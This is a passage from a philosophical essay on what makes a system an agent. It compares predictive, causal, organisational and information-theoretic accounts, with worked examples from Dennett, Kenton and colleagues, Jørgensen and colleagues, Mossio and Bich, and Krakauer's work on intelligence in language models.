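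But what we "already have" seems to depend on who we are. An engineer can predict a simple thermostat without mentioning beliefs. Dennett imagines Martians who could predict people without mentioning beliefs either, by calculating the path of every particle on Wall Street. Suppose they predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see this would miss a real pattern, just as a reasoner could calculate every flash of the glowing spring without learning what the flashes depend on.

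Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian. The Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can match this prediction only by calculating what happens at every junction on the way. We are free to adopt the stance or not, but Dennett holds that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective".

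The pattern is incomplete when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. Dennett thinks that in these cases there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and two interpretations may predict their behaviour equally well. The intentional stance also works a little on clams, apple trees that "decide" when spring has come, and lightning. Dennett therefore accepts that agency comes in degrees, and he does not say how much predictive success it requires.

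### Open choices in a deterministic world

An agent is also supposed to have alternatives, which seems impossible if the laws of physics allow only one future. The philosopher Christian List argues that the conflict comes from mixing two levels of description.

*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) represents a world by its possible histories, each of which assigns a state to every moment. The world is deterministic if any two possible histories that agree up to some moment also agree at every later moment. A many-to-one map σ takes each physical state to an "agential" state, which describes people and their surroundings in psychological terms. Applying σ at every moment turns physical histories into agential ones. An agent can do otherwise at a given moment if two possible agential histories agree up to that moment and the agent then performs an action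 in one but not the other.

For a small example, let the microstate be a string of digits, and let the rule delete the first digit at every step. A person drinks tea if the first digit is 0 and coffee if it is 1, and the agential state records only the drink. These are all the three-digit strings that begin with tea:

| Physical history | Agential history |
|---|---|
| 000 → 00 → 0 | tea, tea, tea |
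| 001 → 01 → 1 | tea, tea, coffee |
| 010 → 10 → 0 | tea, coffee, tea |
| 011 → 11 → 1 | tea, coffee, coffee |

Each string has exactly one future, but the four agential histories share their first state and then branch. At the agential level, both drinks are therefore possible after the first cup of tea.

The mathematics is sound. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that List's model is consistent but deny that it achieves what it needs to philosophically. A natural objection is that the branching reflects only our ignorance of the microstate. Horgan, in *Free Will Is Real*, quotes List's reply that some would call the branching "merely 'epistemic'" but that there are arguments for treating it as real. One of his arguments is that we should use our best theory of human behaviour to decide what people can do. That theory currently describes people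 in terms of their beliefs, desires and options, and physics has no concept of options.

List's case depends mostly on this argument, because branching alone doesn't show that a system has agency. A description of a gas that records only whether the number of molecules in half its box is even or odd also branches when the molecules move deterministically, and nobody would say that the gas had a choice. List needs another reason to think the agential level is a good level of description, and the reason he offers is its predictive success.

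In a deterministic world, a level with open choices is never perfectly closed. The microstate settles the next agential state, so wherever agential histories branch, someone who knew the microstate could predict better than someone who knew only the agential past. If all the strings in the example are equally likely, the exact string gives one bit of information about the next drink and the earlier drinks give none. The intentional stance is compatible with imperfect closure, since it usually narrows the options without reducing them to one.

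Two critics argue that physical facts still matter. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2019) starts from assumptions List accepts and uses a probabilistic model to argue that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the agential level. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* describes an "atomic slit case" in which physical information bears on what an agent can do. Such objections are attractive partly because the failure of closure shows that the microstate is relevant to what the agent will do. The dispute is over whether this also makes it relevant to what the agent can do, and I doubt that any fact about coarse-graining could settle that.

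### Whether it would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it knew its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is well suited to stopping the water, but it is not an agent under this definition, because it would have behaved the same way in a wider pipe, where it would not have stopped the water.

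Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Now an experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. Going right now succeeds with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left. It should also switch if q stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that p falls to 0.25.

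Kenton and colleagues separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position in one trial, from "mechanisms", the rules that produce them. The slip probability and the mouse's own policy are both mechanisms. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which ones respond. Two further tests identify the agent and its goal:

- If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, its policy should stop responding to the location of the cheese. This shows that it was responding for the sake of a result.
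- If its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, its policy should stop responding to the ice. This shows that it cares about position only as a means to cheese.

They prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals under several assumptions. The most demanding are that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can set every mechanism in a way the agents can learn about. Real mice don't always respond optimally, and few experiments outside a computer allow that kind of control. Still, the idea improves on the intentional stance in one respect. A description that only fits what a system does can be right by accident, so this approach also requires it to predict what the system would do after a change.

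MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the result depends on how someone draws the model. In the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent only if the model has separate variables for mechanisms, although the causal model is essentially the same without them. They prefer a continuous score based on how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour. This is closer to Dennett's view that agency is a matter of degree.

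### When every mechanism is an agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) keep the distinction between variables and mechanisms but state the definition more generally. They ask when several agents make up one larger agent, partly because a group of simple AI systems might acquire goals that none of its members has.

A utility function U gives a number to each outcome. A mechanism is an agent with that utility if, whatever the other mechanisms are, it follows a policy s that makes the expected utility as high as possible:

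s ∈ argmax E[U].

This is "best response" rationality, and the definition also allows other kinds.

This definition is too broad. If U is 5 for every outcome, every policy achieves the maximum, so every mechanism, including the rock in the pipe, is an agent with this utility. As Jørgensen and colleagues put it, such a description makes no false predictions only because it makes no predictions with any content. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently, given the same inputs, under at least two settings of the other mechanisms, and the rock does not meet this condition.

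The condition excludes things that never change, but it admits some things that change for no purpose. Suppose a wooden door warps when the climate turns damp, and the same push then moves it less. Its rule for responding to a push has changed with its surroundings. If we assign the door a constant utility, any change is optimal, so the door satisfies the condition. Kenton and colleagues' first test excludes it, because the door would warp just as much if its opening and closing had no effect on anything. Another remedy would be to require a utility that rules out some responses, so that the description could be false.

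### One agent made of two

To decide when a group is an agent, Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simple one. One map, τ, translates detailed values into simple ones, and another, ω, translates interventions. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

P(τ(V); y) = P*(V*; ω(y))

for every detailed intervention y that ω covers. The left side is what we get by intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result. The right side is what we get by translating the intervention and making it in the simple model. This is the commuting diagram again, with interventions in place of the passage of time. The abstraction is "strong" if every intervention in the simple model also corresponds to some intervention in the detailed one. A group is a collective agent if some abstraction represents it by a single mechanism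 that meets the definition of an agent.

One example is a common design for programs that learn by trial and reward. An actor chooses an action, and a critic predicts the reward each action will bring. Neither part seeks the actual reward. The actor's utility is the predicted reward of its action, whether or not the prediction is right. The critic's utility is highest when its prediction y matches the actual reward r, for example −(r − y)², so it scores as well by correctly predicting no reward as by correctly predicting a large one.

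Suppose that going left leads to room B with probability 0.2 and going right leads there with probability 0.9, and that otherwise the program ends up in room A. A reward appears with probability 0.1 in room A and 0.8 in room B. The critic's best predictions are

left: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24,  right: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73,

so the actor goes right. If someone swaps the two rooms' rewards, the best predictions become 0.66 and 0.17, and the actor goes left. In both cases the program does what a single agent seeking reward would do.

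Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of these probabilities. A model that contains only the action, the room and the reward is a strong abstraction of the full one, and its single agent maximises reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested this coarser model without deriving it. They also showed that a plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent leads to the wrong conclusion that the program has no incentive to influence its rewards.

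The abstraction has a limited domain, like any effective theory. The map ω does not cover interventions on the critic. If someone froze the critic's predictions at 0.24 and 0.73 before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep going right, and describing the program as a single agent that pursues reward would no longer predict its behaviour.

Players who share a goal can still fail to act as a single agent. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if two separate players are both choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there. The two-player model therefore has a stable outcome that the single-agent model lacks, so the pair is not a single best-response agent. The players become one if each assumes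 that the other will make the same choice.

### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot be non-trivial agents. In a strong abstraction, one mechanism can represent a group of parts. That mechanism is not a non-trivial agent if the parts all follow fixed rules, whatever happens to the mechanisms elsewhere, and if the abstraction preserves every distinction among the mechanism's inputs. Under these conditions, the group never changes its response to an input because none of its parts do.

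The condition on inputs is essential. Imagine a lamp that lights up when it detects red and stays dark when it detects blue, and a coarse description in which both inputs count as "coloured". If 90 per cent of coloured inputs are red, the lamp lights up for 90 per cent of them. If the share of red inputs falls to 10 per cent, it lights up for only 10 per cent. Under the coarse description, the lamp seems to have changed its policy, although its rule is the same. Coarse-graining can therefore hide what a system responds to and make it appear to adapt.

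This makes the theorem less decisive for animals than it seems. A mouse that learns where the cheese is changes its response to the same three squares. But if we count everything it has experienced as an input, it may have followed one fixed learning rule throughout. Whether its policy adapts therefore depends on whether we count its memories as inputs or as part of the policy. This point is very close to MacDermott and colleagues' objection.

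### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues tested the approach in a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is a country's own pollution and Q the world total, each citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where a, b and d differ from person to person. The terms represent the benefit of polluting, a cost that grows with the country's own pollution, and the harm from pollution worldwide. The experimenters then lowered a for many citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium.

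The simple model treats each country as a single agent with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². A country's best choice is q = A/2B − (D/B)Q, so it pollutes less when others pollute more. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens' preferences change the countries' preferences. The experimenters assumed that these changes affected only the ratio A/B. They compared the model's predictions for 500 new cases with a baseline in which pollution stayed the same.

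| Voting rule | Change in error | Error, baseline | Error, countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so the country is exactly an agent of the assumed kind, and the small error comes from the network's training. The formula's success under the median rule is more informative, because nothing guarantees in advance that it will fit there.

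Under the random-dictator rule, a randomly drawn citizen decides for each country. Each country still has a goal, since it follows its dictator's utility, and the formula fits exactly once we know who the dictators are. The model fails because the goal changes with every draw and we can't tell from the citizens' preferences who will be drawn. If we define agency by prediction, we have to call such a country a poor agent, or a different agent each time. That seems reasonable to me, since we would say much the same of a person who woke up with new goals every morning.

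The baseline is also weak. Beating a model in which no country responds shows that the countries do respond in the expected way. To show that assuming goals improves the predictions, the experimenters would need to compare the goal-based model with a network that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without assuming that countries have goals. They built the simulation as a proof of concept and did not include this comparison.

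### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency makes sense without a "reference frame". They start from a common definition with four parts and find a free choice in each:

- An agent has a boundary. When someone feels their way with a stick, the stick may belong to the person or to the surroundings.
- An agent is the source of its actions. Which part of a system counts as the source depends on the causal variables in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.
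- An agent has goals. A broken thermostat that is stuck at 20 degrees might have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a utility that is always zero fits any behaviour whatever.
- An agent adapts. A policy that gives different answers to different inputs adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on an "arbitrary" choice of commitments. They support this with philosophical arguments and leave a formal proof to future work.

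Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply that this makes agency a property of perspectives rather than an objective feature of systems. They classify systems by their internal information processing instead of their behaviour. The lowest class passes information on without changing its kind, the next transforms it by a fixed rule, and the highest changes its own rule as a result of its activity. A system must belong to the highest class to be an agent.

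We still need a frame when we look inside a system. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in the lowest class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch on and off, in the middle one. The class presumably depends on whether the switch's current position counts as a memory. Deciding whether a system changes its own rule raises the same problem as the learning mouse.

Their reply also moves too quickly from "relative to a frame" to "not objective". The speed of a passenger on a train depends on whether we measure it from the seat or from the platform, but everyone agrees on it once the frame is specified. The question is whether frames for agency are as easy to specify, and whether some are better than others. Abel and colleagues weaken their own word "arbitrary" by suggesting that we choose frames by how well they predict or explain. By that standard, the goal of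 the broken thermostat is a poor choice, because saying that it wants 20 degrees predicts nothing more than saying that it is stuck there.

### A thermostat and a company

A working thermostat is a harder case. Dennett allows it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on. But he notes that the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it is specific to heat. If we gave it eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would fit fewer and fewer other roles, and it would be harder to deny that it had beliefs about this room. Dennett sees no sharp line between the simple thermostat and the more elaborate one.

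For an ordinary thermostat, the goal description "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is hardly shorter than the mechanical description "it turns the boiler on below 19 and off above 21". The two descriptions also predict different behaviour in Kenton and colleagues' example, where the heater is replaced with a machine that cools. An agent that wanted a warm room and learned of the change would leave the machine off when the room was cold. The thermostat turns it on and makes the room colder, as the mechanical description predicts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. They say the same of most programs that learn by reward and then stop learning. Biological accounts would also exclude the thermostat, because it does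 not maintain its own organisation.

Suppose a company makes an item for 10 euros and sells 100 − 2p of them at a price of p euros. Its profit, (p − 10)(100 − 2p), is highest at a price of 30 euros. If customers become more sensitive to price, so that it sells only 100 − 4p, the best price falls to 17.50 euros. If the company finds this out and lowers its price to about 17.50, it passes the test that the thermostat failed. The description "it wants profit" then predicted the new price without including any information about individual employees.

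Nobody in the company needs to want profit for this to work. The sales staff may care about volume and the accountants about accurate forecasts, much like the actor and the critic. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a similar view from List and the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world and states that motivate it, and can process both, even if its members share no beliefs or desires.

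A company can also fail this test. If its price depends mainly on which manager is on duty, facts about the managers still matter even when we know the company's supposed goal, and we would predict the price better by following the managers. The same company might set prices as a single agent and hire staff like a random dictatorship. Someone who says that "the company wants" something should therefore specify which decisions this is meant to predict, and check whether the prediction still holds when the staff change.

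## Agency as organisation that a system maintains for itself

Many biologists and philosophers of biology think that agency depends on how a system works inside, and that an agent's goals come from its own organisation instead of from whoever describes it. The predictive view, by contrast, counts a company as an agent if the goal of making a profit predicts its prices well enough, whatever goes on inside it. They think this leaves out what matters most, because although goals may help us predict a company, a chess program and a bacterium, only the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself to exist.

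Kagan and colleagues give a general reason to examine a system's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. Behaviour can hide a capacity, as when the best poker player at a table loses with bad cards, and two systems that behave alike can have very different mechanisms. Asking what a system would do in other conditions partly addresses this problem, but it doesn't explain why anything should count as success or failure for the system itself.

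### A cell that rebuilds its own parts

*Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) distinguishes processes from constraints. A process transforms matter and energy, as when a cell breaks down sugar. A constraint steers a process and stays the same for as long as the process takes. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged.

Over hours or days, enzymes wear out, membranes leak and DNA breaks. A cell survives because its constraints rebuild one another. The membrane keeps the enzymes together, and some of those enzymes make the fatty molecules that form the membrane. Ribosomes build the enzymes by following instructions copied from the DNA. Other enzymes repair the DNA, and the ribosomes contain proteins that earlier ribosomes built. This arrangement, in which each constraint depends on others and helps maintain others, is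 called closure of constraints. Only the constraints form a closed circle, so the cell still needs food from outside. A thermostat and a boiler also form a loop, but neither builds the switch or the pipes that the loop depends on.

Closure of constraints is different from predictive closure, though the two are easy to confuse. A coarse description has predictive closure when its future values can be predicted from its present ones. This is true of the density, flow and temperature of a gas, but the gas doesn't repair its box. A cell has closure of constraints, yet there may be no short list of variables from which its behaviour can be predicted.

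Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, use closure of constraints to explain purpose. A membrane pump's function is what it contributes to keeping the cell going, including the processes that will replace the pump. A pump that stops doing this has failed by a standard that comes from the cell, whereas the standard for a hammer comes from its user.

Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, make the stronger claim that related parts have irreducible properties and causal powers of their own. A closed membrane can confine things and scattered fat molecules can't, but a microstate already specifies where every molecule is, so the membrane's ability to confine things could still follow from it. The example supports weak emergence but doesn't make strong emergence any less doubtful.

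### Individuals that carry information forward

To ask whether something maintains itself, we need to know where it ends and its surroundings begin. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020), David Krakauer, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. Let S be the present state of a candidate, E the state of its surroundings and S′ the candidate's next state. The information that S and E together supply about S′ splits into two parts:

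I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S).

The theory has three measures, one for each form of individuality:

- Organismal individuality, I(S; S′), is what the candidate's state tells us about its own next state.
- Colonial individuality, I(S; S′ | E), is what its state adds once we know the surroundings.
- Driven individuality, I(E; S′ | S), is what the surroundings add once we know the candidate's state.

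They can differ a great deal even when S and E are each a single fair coin toss, independent of the other:

| Rule for the next state | Organismal | Colonial | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the candidate's own state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Copy the surroundings | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 1 if the two states differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the last row, neither state predicts anything on its own, but the two together determine the outcome. When the driven measure is zero, the candidate is closed in the predictive sense, but with respect to its surroundings rather than its parts.

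Researchers can try different boundaries and compare the scores. Individuality is then a matter of degree and doesn't require a skin or a cell wall, so candidates range from molecules to cultures. But a memory chip that just keeps a random bit behaves like the first row and scores highly. The measures detect that information persists, whether or not the individual does anything to preserve it, so they can't identify agents without a further condition.

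Krakauer makes a bolder claim about agency in an interview by Middlebrooks (2025), *David Krakauer reflects on the foundations and future of complexity science*. He says broken symmetries are only weakly incompatible with physics, because the system still obeys physical laws even though they don't determine which state we find. The deeper break comes "when the particle thinks". Krakauer says agency, intention and will break the fundamental assumption of all physics because they involve "self-determining particles". He takes this to be the origin of both life and the subject matter of complexity science.

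There is no evidence for this if it means that particles inside an animal disobey the usual equations. Krakauer's example of DNA suggests a more modest reading. Physics permits any sequence of the four bases, but only a tiny share make working proteins, and we need the history of life to explain why organisms contain those. Likewise, we need to know that someone wanted new socks to explain why they turned right on leaving home. Such explanations are a good reason to have sciences other than physics, but they don't require an exception to physical law.

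Krakauer also warns that such higher-level labels can fail. The labels "cooperator" and "defector", which game theorists once hoped to use to predict people, don't correspond to stable psychological states. "Agent" could fail in the same way, so it needs a precise criterion.

### Conditions on what happens inside

Three recent proposals offer one. For Kagan and colleagues, only systems in the highest of their three classes, whose rules change with their own activity, can be agents. If I is the input, R the response and T the rule that transforms one into the other, then, apart from noise,

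R(t) = T(t)[I(t)]  and  T(t + 1) = G(T(t), R(t)).

Kagan and colleagues simulated three devices driven by the same kind of repeating signal. A thermostat switch responded at once. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages, responded with a small, fixed delay. A memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity responded with a delay that grew over time. The condition excludes thermostats, simple reflexes and fixed filters. The adaptive memristor meets it, though few people would call that device an agent, but Kagan and colleagues claim only that the condition is necessary for agency.

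The adaptive memristor raises the same problem as the learning mouse, because it drops to the middle class if we count its sensitivity as part of its memory. The simulated thermostat is also a poor model of a real one, because a timer switches it regardless of its input.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, want a coarse level with a law of its own. They first show why an ordinary macrostate isn't enough. Let x be the state of the parts and X = b(x) the macrostate. Even if the macrostate appears in the rule for the parts, we can substitute it away:

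x(t + 1) = p(x(t), X(t)) = p(x(t), b(x(t))) = p′(x(t)).

Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X has no effect of its own, even if it makes prediction easier. They therefore reject definitions of agency that rely on the intentional stance.

Ohmura and colleagues solve this by adding a list of symbols, c, that selects which equation the parts adjust to satisfy. Suppose X(d) = 2d + x and Y(d) = 3d + y are two operations on a number d, and the parts can adjust x and y. The symbols might select the equation X(Y(d)) = Y(X(d)), which means that the order of the operations makes no difference. Doing Y first gives 6d + 2y + x, and doing X first gives 6d + 3x + y, so the parts adjust until y = 2x. The symbols then change by a law of their own and select another equation, and the parts adjust again. Ohmura and colleagues identify that law with the "I" that starts an action. Their account excludes anything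 whose coarse level only summarises its parts, and anything whose goal never changes.

But a heating system seems to meet the formal conditions if a timer sets it to match the bedroom's temperature to the hall's by day and to the kitchen's by night. The timer is also physical, and once the microstate includes it, the microstate again determines everything the system does. The symbols are therefore independent only of the parts that someone chose to call the base. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how a system would arrive at meaningful goals.

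The third proposal develops closure of constraints. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a diagram of what builds what leaves out how long everything takes. Suppose a vital part of a cell lasts ten hours. If the cell needs two hours to replace it, the cell can survive, but if it needs twenty, the same diagram describes a dying cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore give each process its own delay, and they separate four conditions:

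- An autonomous system regenerates the constraints that make it work.
- A goal-directed system tends to keep itself viable.
- An agent also uses its present state and traces of its past to adjust its dealings with its surroundings before a disturbance has run its course.
- An open-ended system can change the range of things it is able to do.

Flames, hurricanes and thermostats can be stable, but they don't qualify as agents. Neither does a virus outside a host, because it can't regenerate its own constraints. A machine could qualify if it repaired itself, had its own standards of viability and anticipated events. The distinction between autonomy and agency remains unclear, because López-Díaz and Gershenson also argue that closure over time already brings a primitive kind of anticipation. They have to choose a coarse-graining of each part to turn their diagrams into probabilities, so this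 approach still depends on the choice of variables.

### Whether biologists need the concept

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) call the idea a concept without a research programme. They mainly criticise the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They think there are only two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the pursuit of goals that an animal represents in its mind, which requires a complex nervous system.

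Several of their arguments also apply to more modest accounts. If a goal is any state that a system reliably reaches from many starting points, then death is a goal of every animal. Researchers can predict when wound healing will fail by studying signalling molecules, but not by saying that the organism aims to heal. Experimenters can't test whether "the whole organism" caused something, because they can't disturb the whole without disturbing its parts.

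One of their examples is especially hard to explain if goals derive from self-maintenance. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males that experimenters kept away from females lived longer. The behaviour can be explained as a way to leave offspring, but not as a way for the animal to maintain itself.

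DiFrisco and Gawne accept that a cell's parts are organised so as to maintain the cell, but they object that researchers can describe and explain this without the word "agency".

In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Ball replies that agency is a phenomenon to explain, not a rival to mechanisms or natural selection. Physicists still use the concept of melting even though they can explain it with hydrogen bonds. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it doesn't predict whether a particular fox will give up because it is tired or has young to protect. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how organisms weigh such considerations.

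This answers the charge that agency is mysterious. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the concept adds nothing to an explanation, because the comparison with melting sets a high standard. Physicists can calculate when a magnet will lose its magnetisation, but biologists have no comparable equation for when a fox will give up. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend the concept on more practical grounds. Explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones, and they can suggest hypotheses about how something works. That is a good reason to use them, but it is essentially the same reason as the predictive view's. López-Díaz and Gershenson share the complaint about untestable claims and propose measurable signs of agency, which they describe as provisional.

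### A bacterium, an ant colony and a software agent

A bacterium is the clearest case for the organisational view, since it builds and repairs nearly everything that keeps it alive. Its claim to agency is weaker on the predictive view. When lactose is present and glucose is scarce, the gut bacterium *E. coli* switches on genes for digesting lactose. The rule "switch on when lactose is present and glucose is low" is as short as saying that the bacterium wants food. The two descriptions make different predictions when biologists add IPTG, a molecule that switches on the same genes but that the cell can't digest. The bacterium makes the useless enzymes anyway, as the mechanical description predicts. In this respect it resembles the thermostat that runs a cooling machine in a cold room, although its other behaviour might give it a stronger claim to agency on this view.

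The two views may agree about an ant colony. Workers feed the larvae that will replace them and repair the nest that shelters the queen, who produces new workers. Mossio and Bich allow that systems larger than an organism, such as symbioses or ecosystems, might achieve closure. To test whether a colony does, researchers could stop one activity at a time and see which others fail. On the predictive view, they should instead move the food or remove some foragers, and check whether the colony's supposed goal predicts its response without data on individual ants. DiFrisco and Gawne would call group-level agency an optional redescription, as they do for flocks of birds.

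The disagreement is sharpest over software agents, programs that pursue a task by choosing and carrying out a series of steps. If a program asked to fix a bug finds another way when its usual tool is blocked, and does the same across many tasks and obstacles, its goal predicts its behaviour well, so it is an agent on the predictive view. It is not one on the organisational view, because people make its chips, supply its power and set its task. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, conclude that any agency a machine seems to have reflects that of its makers. Mossio and Bich think closure outside biology is highly unlikely, while López-Díaz and Gershenson treat its absence from today's machines as a fact about engineering. A program that copied and repaired its own files would still depend, like a virus, on machinery that it can't rebuild.

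If goals come from self-maintenance, knowing how a system maintains itself should help us predict how it will respond to a threat it has never met. Researchers could compare such predictions with ones based only on goals inferred from past behaviour. Better predictions for organisms would favour the view that goals depend on closure of constraints. If inferred goals worked equally well for organisms and for software, closure would add nothing to prediction. A supporter could still reply that closure makes a goal the system's own, whether or not it improves predictions. Biologists could then check whether a system has closure, but no experiment on its behaviour would show that agency requires it.

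## Intelligence as the use of coarse descriptions inside a system

Most of the coarse descriptions discussed so far help an observer. An engineer uses pressure to predict a gas, and a biologist may use goals to predict a bacterium. A system can also use a coarse description itself, as when a person judges where a ball will land without considering its atoms. Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems. They applied this idea to large language models in 2025, and the mathematical results of 2026 are a good test of their conclusions.

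### Structure from simple parts and structure from the world

Squeezing a quartz crystal produces a voltage across it. No single atom of silicon or oxygen can do this, and nobody designed, trained or bred the atoms for it. Krakauer and colleagues call such cases "knowledge-out", because complex behaviour comes out of many simple parts that follow simple rules.

Organisms, brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, meaning that their structure comes largely from an existing complex environment. Evolution or learning adjusts their components one by one to fit that environment. Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts the next word well in an enormous body of text. The model can then write correct French because the grammar was already in the text.

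Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent levels. In a flock, each bird keeps a little distance, flies the way its neighbours fly and stays near the group. Evolution shaped these habits, but the flock avoids obstacles collectively, and a few collective variables describe its movement. Krakauer and colleagues also give the example of the Hopfield network, the model of memory mentioned earlier.

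One system can have both knowledge-out and knowledge-in features. The magnet whose spins settle into a fixed jumble orders at its critical temperature like any other magnet, and that ordering is knowledge-out. But if someone had chosen the interactions so that the jumble formed a portrait, the portrait would be knowledge-in. Asking where a particular feature came from is therefore more useful than classifying the whole system.

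### What a high score leaves open

Krakauer and colleagues conclude that performance alone can't establish emergence in a knowledge-in system. In the extreme case, training would give the system a separate internal counterpart for every detail of its environment, and it would perform perfectly without any coarse description. Researchers therefore have to look inside the system for coarse variables that explain its behaviour and screen off the individual weights.

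A sudden improvement is not enough either. In one series of language models, accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose from 1 per cent with 6 billion parameters to 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. But a three-digit answer counts as correct only if all three digits are right. If a model gets each digit right independently, its accuracy per digit rises much more steadily, from 22 to 43 to 93 per cent. Krakauer and colleagues cite one study that found some abilities improved smoothly on more gradual measures, and others that questioned how general this was.

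Performance can show something about how a system works if the range of questions is large enough. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has one bit of storage for every five million pairs, so it can't hold a list of the sums. If it adds randomly chosen pairs correctly, it must use something far shorter than a list. A pocket calculator would pass the same test, though, and passing wouldn't show whether the model uses one rule or thousands of rules of thumb.

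### Calculators and the inverse square law

Calculators contain very efficient methods. One that Krakauer and colleagues mention is Stirling's formula,

n! ≈ √(2πn) · (n/e)ⁿ,

which approximates the product of all whole numbers up to n. For n = 10 it gives about 3,598,700, less than 1 per cent below the true value of 3,628,800. But a calculator can't draw an analogy between this formula and another one it uses, or modify a rule to do something new. Krakauer and colleagues therefore call calculators capable but not intelligent. Their functions aren't emergent either, since engineers put them there.

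The inverse square law is their example of a concept that intelligence can use. Anything that spreads evenly in all directions from a point covers a sphere of area 4πr² at distance r, so its strength falls in proportion to 1/r². Physicists apply the law to gravity, electric charge, light and sound. Someone who understands why the law holds can also adapt it. For example, sound that has travelled far in a shallow sea spreads only sideways, over a circle of length 2πr, so its intensity falls roughly in proportion to 1/r.

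Krakauer and colleagues summarise intelligence as "less is more". They describe it as a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly, with few concepts and little energy, and to reuse those concepts elsewhere. A mathematician explains more and more with a modest set of ideas, whereas a system that needs a new mechanism for every new problem does "more with more". Compact ideas are also easy to pass on. People teach mathematics with a few figures and symbols, without copying the strengths of the connections between their neurons.

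In 2025 they judged that intelligence of this kind was unproven in language models, which at best had emergent capabilities. They saw little reason to expect such intelligence, because developers had pursued benchmark scores by using huge numbers of parameters. But they expected many of the models' capabilities to exceed human ones, as calculators have long outperformed people at arithmetic.

### A neural structure built by a sentence

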